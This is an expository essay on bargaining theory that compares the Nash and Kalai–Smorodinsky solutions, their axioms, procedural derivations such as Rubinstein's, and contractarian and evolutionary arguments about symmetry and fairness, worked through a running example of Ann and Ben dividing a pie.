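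Incentives may be more helpful. Under the Nash rule, the second party in Kapeller and Steinerberger's example would gain by concealing the option worth (0.8, 0.65). Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ann gains by producing offers that nobody will use, and Ben gains by having options excluded before the arbitrator sees them. An arbitrator who worries mainly about concealment of this kind has some reason to prefer monotonicity, and one who worries about irrelevant offers has some reason to prefer independence. Neither reason is moral. But both depend on who controls the list of options, and neither applies if Ann, Ben and the arbitrator all know that the list is complete. (Ben would want to conceal the baker's larger offer under either rule.)

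Kapeller and Steinerberger look at a different incentive. They imagine a divorcing couple who accept a bargaining rule but can ask a court to decide who owns a particular vase. The court decides at random, which shifts the baseline slightly in a random direction. In their worked example, the second party gains on average by going to court under either rule, but for small disputes the gain is far smaller under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

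That would be a good practical argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if it held generally, but the example is a special case because its baseline of (0.2, 0.1) is exactly where the Nash outcome reaches a corner of the feasible set. If the baseline were (0.2, 0.2), small random moves would leave both parties' average Nash payoffs unchanged, while the second party would still gain slightly by going to court under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In a broader argument, Kapeller and Steinerberger identify the only scale-invariant rule that removes the incentive altogether, and find that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule seems always to do at least as well for both parties. This is some evidence for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, though the rule it is compared with sometimes wastes possible gains.

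### Other routes to the same rules

If independence is so doubtful, a defender of the Nash rule might try to derive the rule from something else. Lensberg replaces independence with stability. Suppose a rule has divided something among a group, and we then hold some members' utilities fixed and apply the rule again to the others. If the rule is stable, the others get what they already had.

For example, suppose a third person, Eve, joins Ann and Ben, and her utility, like Ann's, equals her share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ann and Eve 0.414 of the pie each and Ben 0.172. Ben could then propose to leave Eve's share alone and apply the same rule to his and Ann's combined share, which would give him 0.224 and leave Ann with less. The Nash rule gives Ann and Eve 0.4 each and Ben 0.2, and applying it again to any two of them changes nothing. Lensberg proves that the Nash rule is the only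 stable rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity, a slightly stronger form of symmetry under which the parties' names don't matter.

John Harsanyi, who introduced the idea in 1959, argued that people won't accept a settlement if they expect to win a concession by challenging one other member of the group. This gives a self-interested person a reason to care about stability, whereas there seemed to be no such reason to care about independence. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989), a book chapter on the same result, notes that stability plays much the same role in the proof as independence but has a "quite different" normative significance. But when there are only two parties, holding one of them fixed leaves nobody for the other to challenge, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule passes the test too. To persuade Ben this way, an arbitrator would have to explain why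 a dispute between two people should depend on what would happen if there were a third.

Stability alone doesn't favour the Nash rule either. Lensberg shows that if we keep stability but replace scale invariance with monotonicity, we get the leximin rule, which maximises the worst-off person's utility, then the next worst-off person's, and so on.

Mariotti's proof from the Suppes–Sen principle uses the fact that if an outcome has a smaller product of utilities than the Nash outcome, then in some units swapping the parties' Nash utilities gives both of them more than that outcome does. For example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky division of the pie is worth (0.618, 0.618). If we multiply Ann's utilities by 0.931, it is worth (0.575, 0.618) and the Nash division is worth (0.621, 0.577). Swapping the Nash utilities gives (0.577, 0.621), which is higher in both places. A scale-invariant rule has to pick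 the same division in both sets of units, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates the principle here. The same argument works against every scale-invariant rule except Nash's.

This proof never deletes an option, so someone who distrusts the imaginary triangle can still accept it. It also works when the parties can't use lotteries. But its main premise is a principle of justice, and a party who doesn't care about justice has no more reason to accept that principle than to accept independence.

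Other axioms can also characterize the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) replaces individual monotonicity with a restricted form of independence and a condition on changes in the disagreement point.

Logically, these results can't give a rule any independent support, because if two lists of axioms each single out the Nash rule, every rule that satisfies one list satisfies the other. Lensberg proves that any stable, continuous and Pareto-optimal rule maximises a sum of functions, one for each person, and every such rule satisfies independence. So someone who is sure that independence is wrong can conclude that stability, or another axiom on the list, is wrong too.

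A new route can still help if it gives someone a reason they didn't have before. Harsanyi's argument could do this for a member of a large group who wants to avoid endless renegotiation, and Mariotti's for someone who already accepts the Suppes–Sen principle. Some routes offer less, such as Rachmilevitch's, which starts from the guarantee that nobody gets less than the smaller of their Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. Adding independence yields the Nash rule, and adding monotonicity yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so Ann and Ben could both accept the guarantee and still have the same dispute.

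Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, looks for common ground in a weaker axiom, which requires independence only when the parties' best possible utilities are equal both before and after outcomes are deleted. Together with scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and a form of Pareto optimality, this axiom yields a large class of rules. Each rule divides each party's utility by that party's maximum and scores an outcome by a weighted product of the resulting fractions, with weights that can vary between outcomes.

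The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are extreme cases. The Nash rule always weights the parties equally, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule puts all the weight on whoever has the smaller fraction. Under a compromise that puts 52 per cent of the weight on that party, Ann gets 0.649 of the pie. If the weight is about 55 per cent or more, she gets 0.618, the same as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

But the class also contains relative utilitarianism, which gives Ann 0.75, and even a rule that scores each outcome by the larger fraction, which would give the whole pie to either Ann or Ben. Nakamura acknowledges that the class is "too broad". Two further axioms, designed for disputes over production technologies, exclude both of these rules but not the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

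### Whether an arbitrator may prefer a coin toss

Peitler rejects both rules because of how they treat chance. Suppose an arbitrator has to award a single indivisible item to Ann or Ben. Both rules recommend a fair coin toss, so an arbitrator who followed either one would strictly prefer the toss to each of its results. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. Peitler concludes that an arbitrator with rational preferences about risk can't follow either rule.

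Breaking a tie between Ann and Ben cannot be the arbitrator's only reason for tossing the coin if we add a third option, in which they share the item and each get a utility of 0.45. Without a coin, both rules (extended in the usual way to disputes without lotteries) recommend sharing. With a coin, both recommend the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each party. The arbitrator would then rank sharing above giving the item to either Ann or Ben, but below a coin toss between those two outcomes.

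Peitler's alternative is relative utilitarianism. For Ann and Ben's pie, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Imagine a dispute without lotteries in which the only Pareto-optimal outcomes are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). A weak symmetry axiom requires the arbitrator to accept both or neither, so both are acceptable.
2. Now allow lotteries. Randomising can't make things better, so both outcomes remain acceptable. It can't make things worse, so every lottery over them is acceptable too. All of these have a total utility of 1.25.
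3. The real pie offers no total above 1.25, so it fits inside this larger problem, and both ideals are still 1. One of the acceptable outcomes, (0.75, 0.5), is feasible with the real pie. A weak independence axiom, which applies only when the ideals don't change, requires the arbitrator to choose it.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy this weak independence axiom, but full independence is incompatible with Peitler's other axioms. This is awkward for Nash's defence because the best reason to accept independence was that the pair should choose like one rational person. If we extend that idea to gambles and keep scale invariance, we have to give up independence.

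Defenders of the coin toss can reply that it is fair because it gives Ann and Ben an equal chance, and that an arbitrator may strictly prefer it for that reason. Peitler, who cites a debate on this point going back to Peter Diamond in 1967, gives three answers. First, people may feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over, but that feeling is an extra benefit of the public toss, so we should test our intuitions on a secret one. Second, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie. Third, a toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator. Peitler thinks fairness requires equal consideration rather than equal outcomes, and notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of its cases.

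These answers are fairly persuasive against someone who values the toss for its fairness, but an error theorist can defend the toss without mentioning fairness. If the arbitrator gives the item to Ann, Ben gets no more than his baseline and has no reason to sign. A toss, even a secret one, gives both of them a reason to sign beforehand, and people who go to arbitration have usually agreed to accept the result before they know who will win. The case in which they can share but can't toss a coin is harder for Peitler. Relative utilitarianism gives the whole item to one of them, because that produces a total utility of 1 and sharing produces only 0.9. Whoever gets nothing would lose nothing by refusing to sign, while both would gain from an agreement to share.

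## Deciding whether rationality requires equal treatment

All five rules open to Ann and Ben satisfy symmetry, so parties in identical positions within the model will receive equal utility. Kapeller and Steinerberger count symmetry among Nash's axioms that "have essentially gone unchallenged". But in 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* that rational people have no special reason to expect a symmetrical outcome. If Schelling is wrong, an arbitrator can defend symmetry as a requirement of rationality, even to a party who cares nothing for impartiality; otherwise the arbitrator needs another defence.

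### One number

Suppose we drop symmetry, keep Nash's other three axioms, and require that nobody fall below the baseline. Apart from two extreme rules that give one party as much as possible, the rules that remain are the weighted Nash solutions, which Anbarci and Sun trace to a 1972 paper by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Each of them maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^a × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−a),

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. For Ann and Ben this is x^a × (1 − x)^((1−a)/2). At its peak, a/x equals (1 − a)/(2(1 − x)), so Ann's share is 2a/(1 + a).

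| Weight on Ann | Her share if Ben didn't mind risk | Her share of the actual pie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.889 |

With the right weight, an arbitrator can defend any division of the pie at all.

The middle column shows where Nash's proof uses symmetry. If Ben didn't mind risk, the feasible set would be the same triangle as in the tariff dispute, and a weighted rule would give Ann exactly a. The proof then works as before, except that the rescaling makes the chosen division worth a to Ann and 1 − a to Ben. Symmetry is needed only in the triangle, where it makes a equal to one half. The other axioms extend that answer to every other dispute.

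The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on symmetry in a similar way. It gives Ann and Ben equal fractions of their ideal gains, but a rule that made Ben's fraction the square of Ann's would also satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Under that rule, Ann would get 0.724 of the pie instead of 0.618.

### From equal skill to shared principles

In 1950, Nash defended symmetry on the grounds that the bargainers are equally skilled. He withdrew this defence in 1953, arguing that skill has no role when rational people know each other's preferences, because haggling consists mostly of misleading the other side about one's own. He instead took symmetry to mean that the mathematical description includes every significant difference between the parties.

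This suits an arbitrator better, because it doesn't depend on how good Ben is at haggling. But it makes symmetry a claim that the description is complete, which Ann may dispute. If Ben is in a hurry and the description leaves this out, he and Ann may differ as bargainers even though the description makes them look identical.

In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1956) tries to derive equal treatment from rationality. He expects the parties in a completely symmetrical situation to share the net gain equally, because neither would grant the other better terms than the other would grant in return. For example, two firms with the same costs, size, resources and personalities would agree on equal profits.

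Harsanyi also revived a model of haggling that Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes as a series of mutual compromises leading to the Nash solution. Suppose Ann demands 0.8 of the pie and Ben offers her 0.4. Ann would lose half the utility she is demanding if she accepted, so she would hold out unless the risk of the talks collapsing exceeded 50 per cent. Ben would risk a collapse only up to 42 per cent rather than give in to her demand. In Zeuthen's model, whoever would run the smaller risk concedes, so Ben raises his offer. If he goes to 0.6, Ann would run a risk of 25 per cent and Ben 29 per cent, so she concedes next. If they continue in small steps, they agree on a share of 0.667 for Ann.

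The rule for conceding already treats the parties alike. Suppose Ben had to concede unless he would run more than twice Ann's risk. They would then settle at 0.8, as they would under a weighted Nash rule that gives Ann a weight of two thirds. Harsanyi excludes such unequal rules by assuming that both parties follow identical rules of behaviour, either because they share principles of rationality or because the same psychological laws govern them. The psychological version is an empirical assumption, and shared principles of rationality would be more useful to an arbitrator, but only if they require Ann and Ben to concede on equal terms.

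### Eighty dollars and twenty

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) splits Harsanyi's position into two claims. The first is that rational people can recognise a particular outcome as the one their situation points to, and the second is that mathematical symmetry determines which outcome this is. Schelling is willing to grant the first but denies that the second follows from rationality.

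Suppose A and B can share $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it, and their utilities are proportional to the money. They quickly agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. B explains that he expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected him to yield, and knew that A knew this. A gives a matching account. Each predicted the other correctly and did as well as possible given that prediction, so we can't say that either made a mistake. Their expectations might have come from a sign on a blackboard that read "A $80, B $20", or from a report that two other people had divided the money this way. Any other grounds would work too, as long as each expects the other to rely on them.

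A defender of symmetry could reply that two people would need extraordinary luck to expect the same unequal division, since there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent so that both get something. Schelling answers that people are good at finding clues. When he asked people each to pick a positive number, trying to match the others, about 40 per cent picked the same one. Equality is an excellent clue, and it may be the only one in a dispute without any context. But disputes usually have a context, and then something else may stand out more.

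The argument shows that an unequal settlement needn't involve any failure of rationality. It doesn't show that such settlements are common, and it gives an arbitrator no reason to recommend one. The argument also applies to the arbitrator's own announcement, which could work just like the sign on the blackboard. If Ben is sure that Ann will hold out for whatever share the arbitrator announces for her, he does better to accept a ninth of the pie than to get nothing. So both parties' willingness to accept a ruling of two thirds for Ann doesn't distinguish it from a ruling of eight ninths.

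Schelling also suggests that Nash's solution may appeal to people because it gives them a clue for coordinating. Suppose two people see the boundary of a feasible set and both win a prize if they independently pick the same point on it. If the boundary has no sharp corner or obvious midpoint, people who know Nash's theory might well choose the Nash point. They might then expect each other to choose it in a real negotiation too. But a stray dot from the printer could serve the same purpose. Braithwaite's solution is a rival mathematical clue that conflicts with Nash's, and Schelling takes this as evidence that mathematicians may not share enough of an aesthetic to coordinate.

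Innocenti (2005), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, finds that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's side of this debate. That might explain how symmetry came to look unchallenged, but it doesn't answer Schelling's example.

### Equal opportunities and unequal results

In another of Schelling's examples, equal opportunity leads to unequal outcomes. The two people negotiate in a room with a turnstile that lets them leave but not return. An offer remains valid after the person who made it has left. Whoever leaves first can therefore demand $80, and the other must choose between $20 and nothing. If a coin toss decides who starts nearer the turnstile, neither has an advantage before the toss, but one still ends up with much more than the other.

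Before the outcome is known, Ann and Ben would both prefer equal weights to an equal chance of an advantage, although someone could call the race equal treatment because each had the same chance of winning. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the weight on Ann is 0.8 or 0.2. Her expected utility is 0.611 and Ben's is 0.575, whereas equal weights would give them 0.667 and 0.577. (In the tariff dispute, each side would value the toss and equal weights the same.) This gives both of them a self-interested reason for equal treatment, but Ann no longer has that reason once she is through the turnstile.

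Schelling also argues that perfectly equal opportunities leave the outcome undetermined. Suppose the talks end at midnight and it takes a minute to record an offer. Each party must then record its last offer without knowing what the other is recording. Either party can force this silent final round by refusing to agree earlier, so neither will accept less beforehand than it expects to get in that round. The outcome therefore depends on what the parties expect from a round in which each writes down a claim and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than is available.

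Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that that silent round has a continuum of equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If Ann claims 70 per cent, Ben can do no better than claim 30, and if he claims 30, she can do no better than claim 70. The same holds for 80 and 20, and for half each. Theorists often select the equal split because it is symmetrical, but Schelling questions that step.

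### Deriving the division from a negotiation

Nash hoped to support the axioms with a model of the negotiation itself. A theorist specifies who can make which offers and when, then works out what self-interested people would do. The best-known success of this "Nash program" is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model.

In Rubinstein's model, two people take turns to propose a division. If one refuses the other's proposal, the next turn is theirs, but delay makes the pie less valuable to both. Suppose for now that Ben, like Ann, values pie in proportion to his share. A delay of one round reduces its value to 0.9 of what it was for Ann and to 0.8 for Ben. If Ann goes first, the solution works like this:

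1. Let v be the share that Ann keeps when it is her turn to propose, and w the share that Ben keeps when it is his.
2. Ben could refuse Ann's proposal and get w a round later, which is worth 0.8w to him now. Ann therefore offers him exactly that, so v = 1 − 0.8w.
3. Ann could likewise refuse Ben's proposal and get v a round later, so w = 1 − 0.9v.
4. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, and w is about 0.357.

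Ann offers Ben 0.286, and he accepts at once. This is the only stable division if neither party believes threats that the other would not want to carry out when the time came. Unlike the silent round, this model has a single solution, and deriving it does not require assuming symmetry.

Ann has an advantage because she goes first and is more patient. If Ben went first, she would get 0.643. When offers follow each other more quickly, a refusal causes less delay, so it matters less who starts. In the limit, Ann gets ln 0.8 / (ln 0.8 + ln 0.9) = 0.679 whoever starts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that limits of this kind are Nash solutions weighted by the parties' relative patience. Ann's weight here is also 0.679.

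The parties may also be in a hurry because the talks might collapse. Binmore and colleagues study this case too, and here the original Ben's dislike of risk matters again. When each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance of ending the talks for good, Ann gets 0.701 if she goes first and 0.631 if Ben does. As the chance of collapse shrinks, both figures approach 0.667, the ordinary Nash division.

This result is impressive because it gives self-interested people who negotiate in this way a reason to settle at the Nash division even if they find independence and symmetry unconvincing. But the equal weights come from the assumption that both parties face the same risk. If Ben believes each refusal is twice as likely to end the talks as Ann believes it is, the limit rises to 0.8.

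A defender of symmetry can correctly say that none of this counts against the axiom. Patience and beliefs about collapse are real differences, so a fuller description would include them, and two people who also matched in those respects would get equal shares. This reply fits Nash's revised account. The weight represents a difference that the smaller model left out.

An arbitrator still has to decide which differences belong in the description. If Ben is impatient because he is hungry, he can object to losing pie because of his impatience, just as he could when hunger made him avoid risk. Appealing to symmetry doesn't answer his objection, because symmetry applies only after someone has decided what counts as an identical position.

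### Choosing the procedure

A different procedure can lead to a different rule. In 1984, Hervé Moulin published a procedure that yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In a simplified version, Ann and Ben each name a number between 0 and 1, and whoever names the larger number proposes a division. If the other person refuses, that person gets the whole pie with a probability equal to the larger number, and otherwise both get nothing.

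Suppose Ann wins by naming 0.5. She has to offer Ben a utility of 0.5, which takes a quarter of the pie, and she keeps the rest. Ben would have done better to name 0.55, since he would then have offered her 0.55 of the pie and had a utility of 0.67. Each has a reason to outbid the other until the number reaches 0.618, but beyond that each would rather lose. If Ann won with 0.7, she would keep only 0.51 of the pie, whereas she would get 0.7 if Ben won with that number.

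Ann prefers rapid alternating offers with a small risk of collapse, and Ben prefers the auction. Both procedures treat the parties alike, except for the order of the first offers, and both require only self-interested behaviour. Choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules now means choosing between these procedures.

Equal weights can also come from the design of the procedure. In Rasmusen's own model, two people choose how tough to be. Toughness increases a person's share but also increases the risk that the talks will break down. In one example, each person's share is proportional to their toughness, and the chance of breakdown is their combined toughness divided by 12. Both choose a toughness of 3. The talks fail half the time, and otherwise the two split the pie equally. (In other versions the chance of failure can be as small as one likes.)

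Someone with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so they have less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards equality. But the model also assumes that equal toughness leads to equal shares. If Ann's toughness counted double when they divided the pie, she would get 0.586 of it, even though she would be less tough than Ben.

If the law requires the candidate country to respond to proposals from the Union, the arbitrator doesn't choose the procedure. A model of those talks then describes the parties' actual alternatives to arbitration, and each can compare a ruling with what it would get by negotiating, whether or not it finds the law just. But no law sets a procedure for Ann and Ben. If the arbitrator picks a hypothetical one, whoever would do better under another can object to the choice, just as they could object to an axiom.

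### Equal rationality without equal shares

Many philosophers want the answer to depend on reason alone, whatever the procedure. Contractarians, who like Gauthier want to derive morality from a bargain, can't simply assume that its terms will be impartial. They could argue for this as follows:

1. Rationality determines exactly one outcome for every bargaining problem.
2. That outcome depends only on the feasible set and the baseline.
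3. In the tariff dispute, swapping the parties changes neither of these.
4. So swapping the parties can't change the outcome, which means that they must get equal utility.

The conclusion follows from the premises, none of which mentions fairness. But in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, Thrasher (2013) holds that symmetry "is a substantive constraint, not an implication of rationality". Thrasher argues that this undermines both Gauthier's theory and theories that use the Nash solution, since they rely on symmetry to get a unique outcome. If they do rely on it, they can't also use uniqueness to establish symmetry. Nash's theorem can't support the first premise above, because its proof assumes symmetry.

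Equal rationality doesn't even guarantee that people in similar positions will act alike. In a case that von Neumann and Morgenstern modelled and Thrasher discusses, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty, and each has to choose between getting off at Canterbury and going on to Dover. Moriarty wants to choose the same station as Holmes, who wants to avoid him. If equal rationality led both to the same station, Holmes would die, but he could have predicted this and chosen the other one. A defender of symmetry can point out that their positions aren't identical, because they want opposite things. Still, the example shows that we can't infer that two people will choose the same just because they are equally rational.

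In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden raises a doubt about the first premise. He describes two footballers on the same team who must choose a direction at the same moment without speaking. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. If both go right, the chance is 11 per cent, and otherwise it is zero. Both should obviously go right. But under the standard theory of rational choice, each player has reason only to do what is best given what the other will do, which means going whichever way the other goes. If a coach tells one player to go right, that doesn't give the player a reason to do so until he has a reason to expect that his teammate will go right too.

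The theory doesn't select an outcome even for these players, who want exactly the same thing. A dispute over shares has the same problem, plus a conflict of interest. Sugden had already argued in 1990 that contractarians can't simply assume that the players' rationality guarantees a single result.

Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, examine a recent attempt to do without this assumption. The philosopher Michael Moehler argued that prudent people who share no moral ideals would still settle on one principle, which guarantees each party's basic needs where possible and divides the rest by bargaining power. Messina and Wiens model their situation as a repeated game between Rowan and Collins and find infinitely many mutually rational divisions. Suppose the Nash solution would give Rowan three quarters, but he expects Collins to insist on a division that gives Rowan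 three eighths. Rowan does best to accept it if it is still better than fighting. Bargaining power can help people choose one of these divisions if they both notice it and expect each other to rely on it, but rationality does not require them to use it.

The strong can also have reason to reject the guarantee of basic needs. Moehler thought they would support it to stop desperate people from fighting. Say there are 100 units to share, fighting would leave Rowan with 60 and Collins with 10, and each needs 30 to live. The Nash solution gives them 75 and 25. Moehler's principle, as Messina and Wiens formalise it, first raises Collins's baseline to 30, then gives Rowan 55 and Collins 45. Rowan would rather fight and get 60. Messina and Wiens prove that in their model, the stronger party always prefers fighting to the split under Moehler's principle when the Nash solution leaves the weaker party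 short of their basic needs and the stronger one could meet their own by fighting.

Gauthier defended a variant of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in 1986 and endorsed the Nash solution in 1993. By 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer treated the problem as one of bargaining. He proposed instead that rational cooperators maximise the smallest proportion of their potential gain that anyone receives. This is close to his 1986 position, but it rests on a new conception of rationality, and a party who accepts only the old one has no reason to follow it.

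### Bargaining without a procedure

Thoma (2015), in *Bargaining and the impartiality of the social contract*, defends symmetry against such doubts and claims to derive it without any moral assumptions. The defence depends on which question contractarians are asking. If they asked what people would agree on under a particular procedure, the answer would vary with the procedure. Thoma reads Gauthier as leaving the procedure open, so that no rule fixes the order of offers or when the talks must end. The derivation then concerns what the parties must believe when they reach an agreement.

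We can reconstruct an argument of this kind for two people in identical positions who are dividing $100. Suppose they lose nothing by talking.

1. A person settles only if they believe that they couldn't get better terms by continuing to talk.
2. Nothing outside the two people limits what either can achieve. If one of them could get $80, so could the other.
3. Suppose they are about to settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. By the second step, B could get $80 as well, so he should keep talking.
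4. The same reasoning applies to every unequal division, so if they settle at all, they settle on $50 each.

This argument doesn't appeal to fairness, and an error theorist can accept every step without believing in moral facts. It also avoids one version of Sugden's objection. Thoma points out that Sugden's case against Gauthier treats the parties as playing a coordination game with a fixed end. Without a deadline, they never reach a last minute in which they have to write down their claims without seeing each other's, so Schelling's midnight argument doesn't apply either.

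However, removing the deadline doesn't make the outcome determinate. Rubinstein's model has a single solution only because delay makes the players worse off. If it doesn't, every division of the money is an equilibrium. Suppose A and B, the two people in Schelling's example, have unlimited time. A can demand $80 in every round and refuse anything less, while B offers $80 in every round and accepts $20. If B holds out, he faces the same offer in the next round. He can therefore correctly believe that more talking wouldn't get him better terms, so the third step fails.

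Thoma concedes part of this. The derivation describes the parties' beliefs once they agree but doesn't explain how those beliefs come to match, and Thoma acknowledges not having shown that the beliefs can converge on only one allocation. As Thoma says, Sugden's argument shows that rationality doesn't settle every game, which leaves open whether it settles this one. But a contractarian who needs a unique agreement has to show that rationality does settle it, and the equilibria with free delay suggest that the ordinary theory of rational choice won't be enough.

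The reply to Thrasher depends on the second step, which is easy to accept if the two people have nothing to go on except their identical positions. But if the blackboard says "A $80, B $20" and each expects the other to follow it, A can get $80 and B can't. Thoma could exclude the blackboard because the question was what people would agree on without outside influences. That is a legitimate way to specify the question, but it adds a non-moral assumption about which information the parties may use, beyond the requirement that each pursue their own ends efficiently. So symmetry may need no moral premise, as Thoma holds, and still not follow from rationality, as Thrasher holds.

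Even if the argument for equal treatment succeeds completely, it applies directly only to people in identical positions, and Ann and Ben differ in their attitudes to risk. An arbitrator still needs scale invariance and independence to get from equal shares in the triangle to two thirds of the pie for Ann, and Ben has already objected to independence.

An arbitrator can use equal weights without claiming that reason demands them. If Ann asks for a weight of 0.8 and her only reason is that she would like more pie, Ben can ask for her weight to be 0.2 on the same grounds. Neither has given the other a reason to agree, and equal weights at least don't require either of them to accept the other's bare preference. Ann has a better case if she can point to something they both already expect to matter. Suppose they have divided their last ten pies with a weight of 0.8 on her, and each expects the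 other to continue. Ann then has a self-interested reason to reject equal weights, and Ben may do badly if he insists on them.

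## Looking to conventions and common judgements of fairness

The shared habit that would give Ann a reason to reject equal weights is a convention, which people follow because they expect others to. Suppose an arbitrator found that people already divide gains by some rule, or would come to do so if they bargained often enough. The arbitrator could cite this as a fact about behaviour, without calling the rule just.

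### How a way of dividing takes hold

Imagine a town where many people like Ann meet many people like Ben, and each pair divides a new pie. Both write down a claim, as in Schelling's silent final round, and get nothing if their claims are incompatible. For simplicity, each Ann can claim only a half or two thirds, and each Ben only a half or a third. Everyone consults a record of earlier claims and makes whichever claim would have the higher expected utility if the next person they met behaved like those on record.

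Suppose the record starts with ten agreements, some at an even split and some at two thirds for Ann. An Ann can be sure of a half, so she claims two thirds only if more than 75 per cent of the Bens on record claimed a third. A Ben can be sure of a third, so he claims a half only if more than about 82 per cent of the Anns claimed a half. At first both may play safe and waste a sixth of the pie. But these safe claims are recorded too, and eventually one side becomes confident enough to claim more. If at least six of the first ten agreements were even splits, the Bens become confident first and the town settles on halves. Otherwise it settles on two thirds for Ann. After that nobody gains by claiming anything else, so the lasting rule depends on the chance mix of the first ten agreements.

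Accidents matter less if people look only at recent claims and occasionally make a random one. An even split starts to unravel once about 18 per cent of recent Anns have claimed two thirds, because Bens then do better to claim less. To upset the convention that gives Anns two thirds, 25 per cent of recent Bens would have to claim a half. Because the even split is easier to upset, in the very long run the town spends most of its time at two thirds, which is the Nash division. The economist Peyton Young published a model of this kind in 1993. Bruner reports in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (2018) that play in Young's model converges on a generalisation of the Nash solution.

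The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf reached a different result in *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018). His bargainers also learn from repeated experience, but they can learn many different conventions for the same problem. He argues that two of these stand out, equal shares of the good and equal payoff gains, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. Equal gains would give Ann 0.618 of the pie instead of half.

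Equal gains make sense only if people can compare gains, and Vanderschraaf takes the result as support for allowing such comparisons. But the comparisons can't come from people's responses to the record, because those responses would be the same if we doubled Ben's utilities. People must therefore already have some way of comparing gains, perhaps because they can see each other's payoffs in money.

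### Competition between whole rules

Bruner asks what happens when people carry a general rule from one dispute to the next. A rule is neutrally stable if a few newcomers who follow another rule can't do better than the residents. If people whose rules conflict get nothing, every rule is neutrally stable, because a newcomer who disagrees with the residents loses every deal. Bruner therefore lets the parties continue after a conflict. They discard any outcome in which someone would get more than either rule would give them, then apply their rules again to what remains.

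Suppose two farmers share a river. All the water would produce three tonnes of grain upstream or one tonne downstream, and they can also split it. Without an agreement, neither can grow anything. Measured in grain, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Upstream | Downstream | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

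If everyone starts out egalitarian, a utilitarian newcomer cannot reach a deal with another farmer, because both rules satisfy independence and discarding other outcomes never changes what they recommend. A newcomer who follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reach a deal. Each round of discarding changes the ideal point and moves the rule's recommendation closer to the egalitarian one, until the two meet. This newcomer does as well as the residents when dealing with them, and better when dealing with another newcomer of the same kind. Once followers of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are common, utilitarians can spread, because these followers concede to them too. Nobody can then displace the utilitarians, since no rule has a higher average payoff than the one that maximises the total.

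Bruner proves that the utilitarian rule is neutrally stable for every mix of bargaining problems, while the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules each lack this stability for some mixes. Gauthier described people who follow his own rule with anyone similarly disposed and otherwise do whatever serves them best. He worried that egoists would exploit a community of such people. Bruner points out that stubborn utilitarians can also invade it, because its members find it in their interest to give way to them.

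These results depend on everyone being upstream half the time. A farmer who is always downstream gets no grain from the utilitarian rule, however stable it is, and would prefer either of the other rules. Bruner grants that people's positions may be correlated with the rules they favour. The model also counts resources instead of utilities, so it is no use to Ann and Ben, because every division of their pie adds up to one pie and the utilitarian rule has no advantage. Bruner calls the analysis a "proof of possibility" and notes that the results might change if outcomes that give someone too little were discarded, as well as those that give someone too much.

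### Fairness as a device for choosing

The economist Ken Binmore separates two questions that these models tend to conflate: where self-interested people would settle, and what they would call fair. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, uses the Nash solution only to answer the first. In his view, the solution has no ethical merit, and whether we like it is as irrelevant as whether we like 2 + 2 = 4. Ethical decisions require interpersonal comparisons, which Nash's axioms exclude.

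The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the evolutionary answer that Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) gives to the second question. Members of a society play the same "game of life" repeatedly, so only customs that are equilibria last. Groups also compete and copy successful groups, which favours efficient customs. But many customs are both stable and efficient, and people need a way to settle on one without fighting over it each time. According to Binmore, fairness norms evolved to do this.

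Binmore also hypothesises that the norms recommend what people would agree to if their identities were going to be reassigned at random afterwards, and that people implicitly work this out when they judge fairness. At the river, he thinks they would not agree to send all the water upstream, even though this gives the highest average. He refuses to assume that people can commit themselves unless something holds them to it, and whoever turned out to be downstream would have no reason to honour a promise to take nothing. He aims to reach an egalitarian conclusion similar to Rawls's while assuming only rational self-interest.

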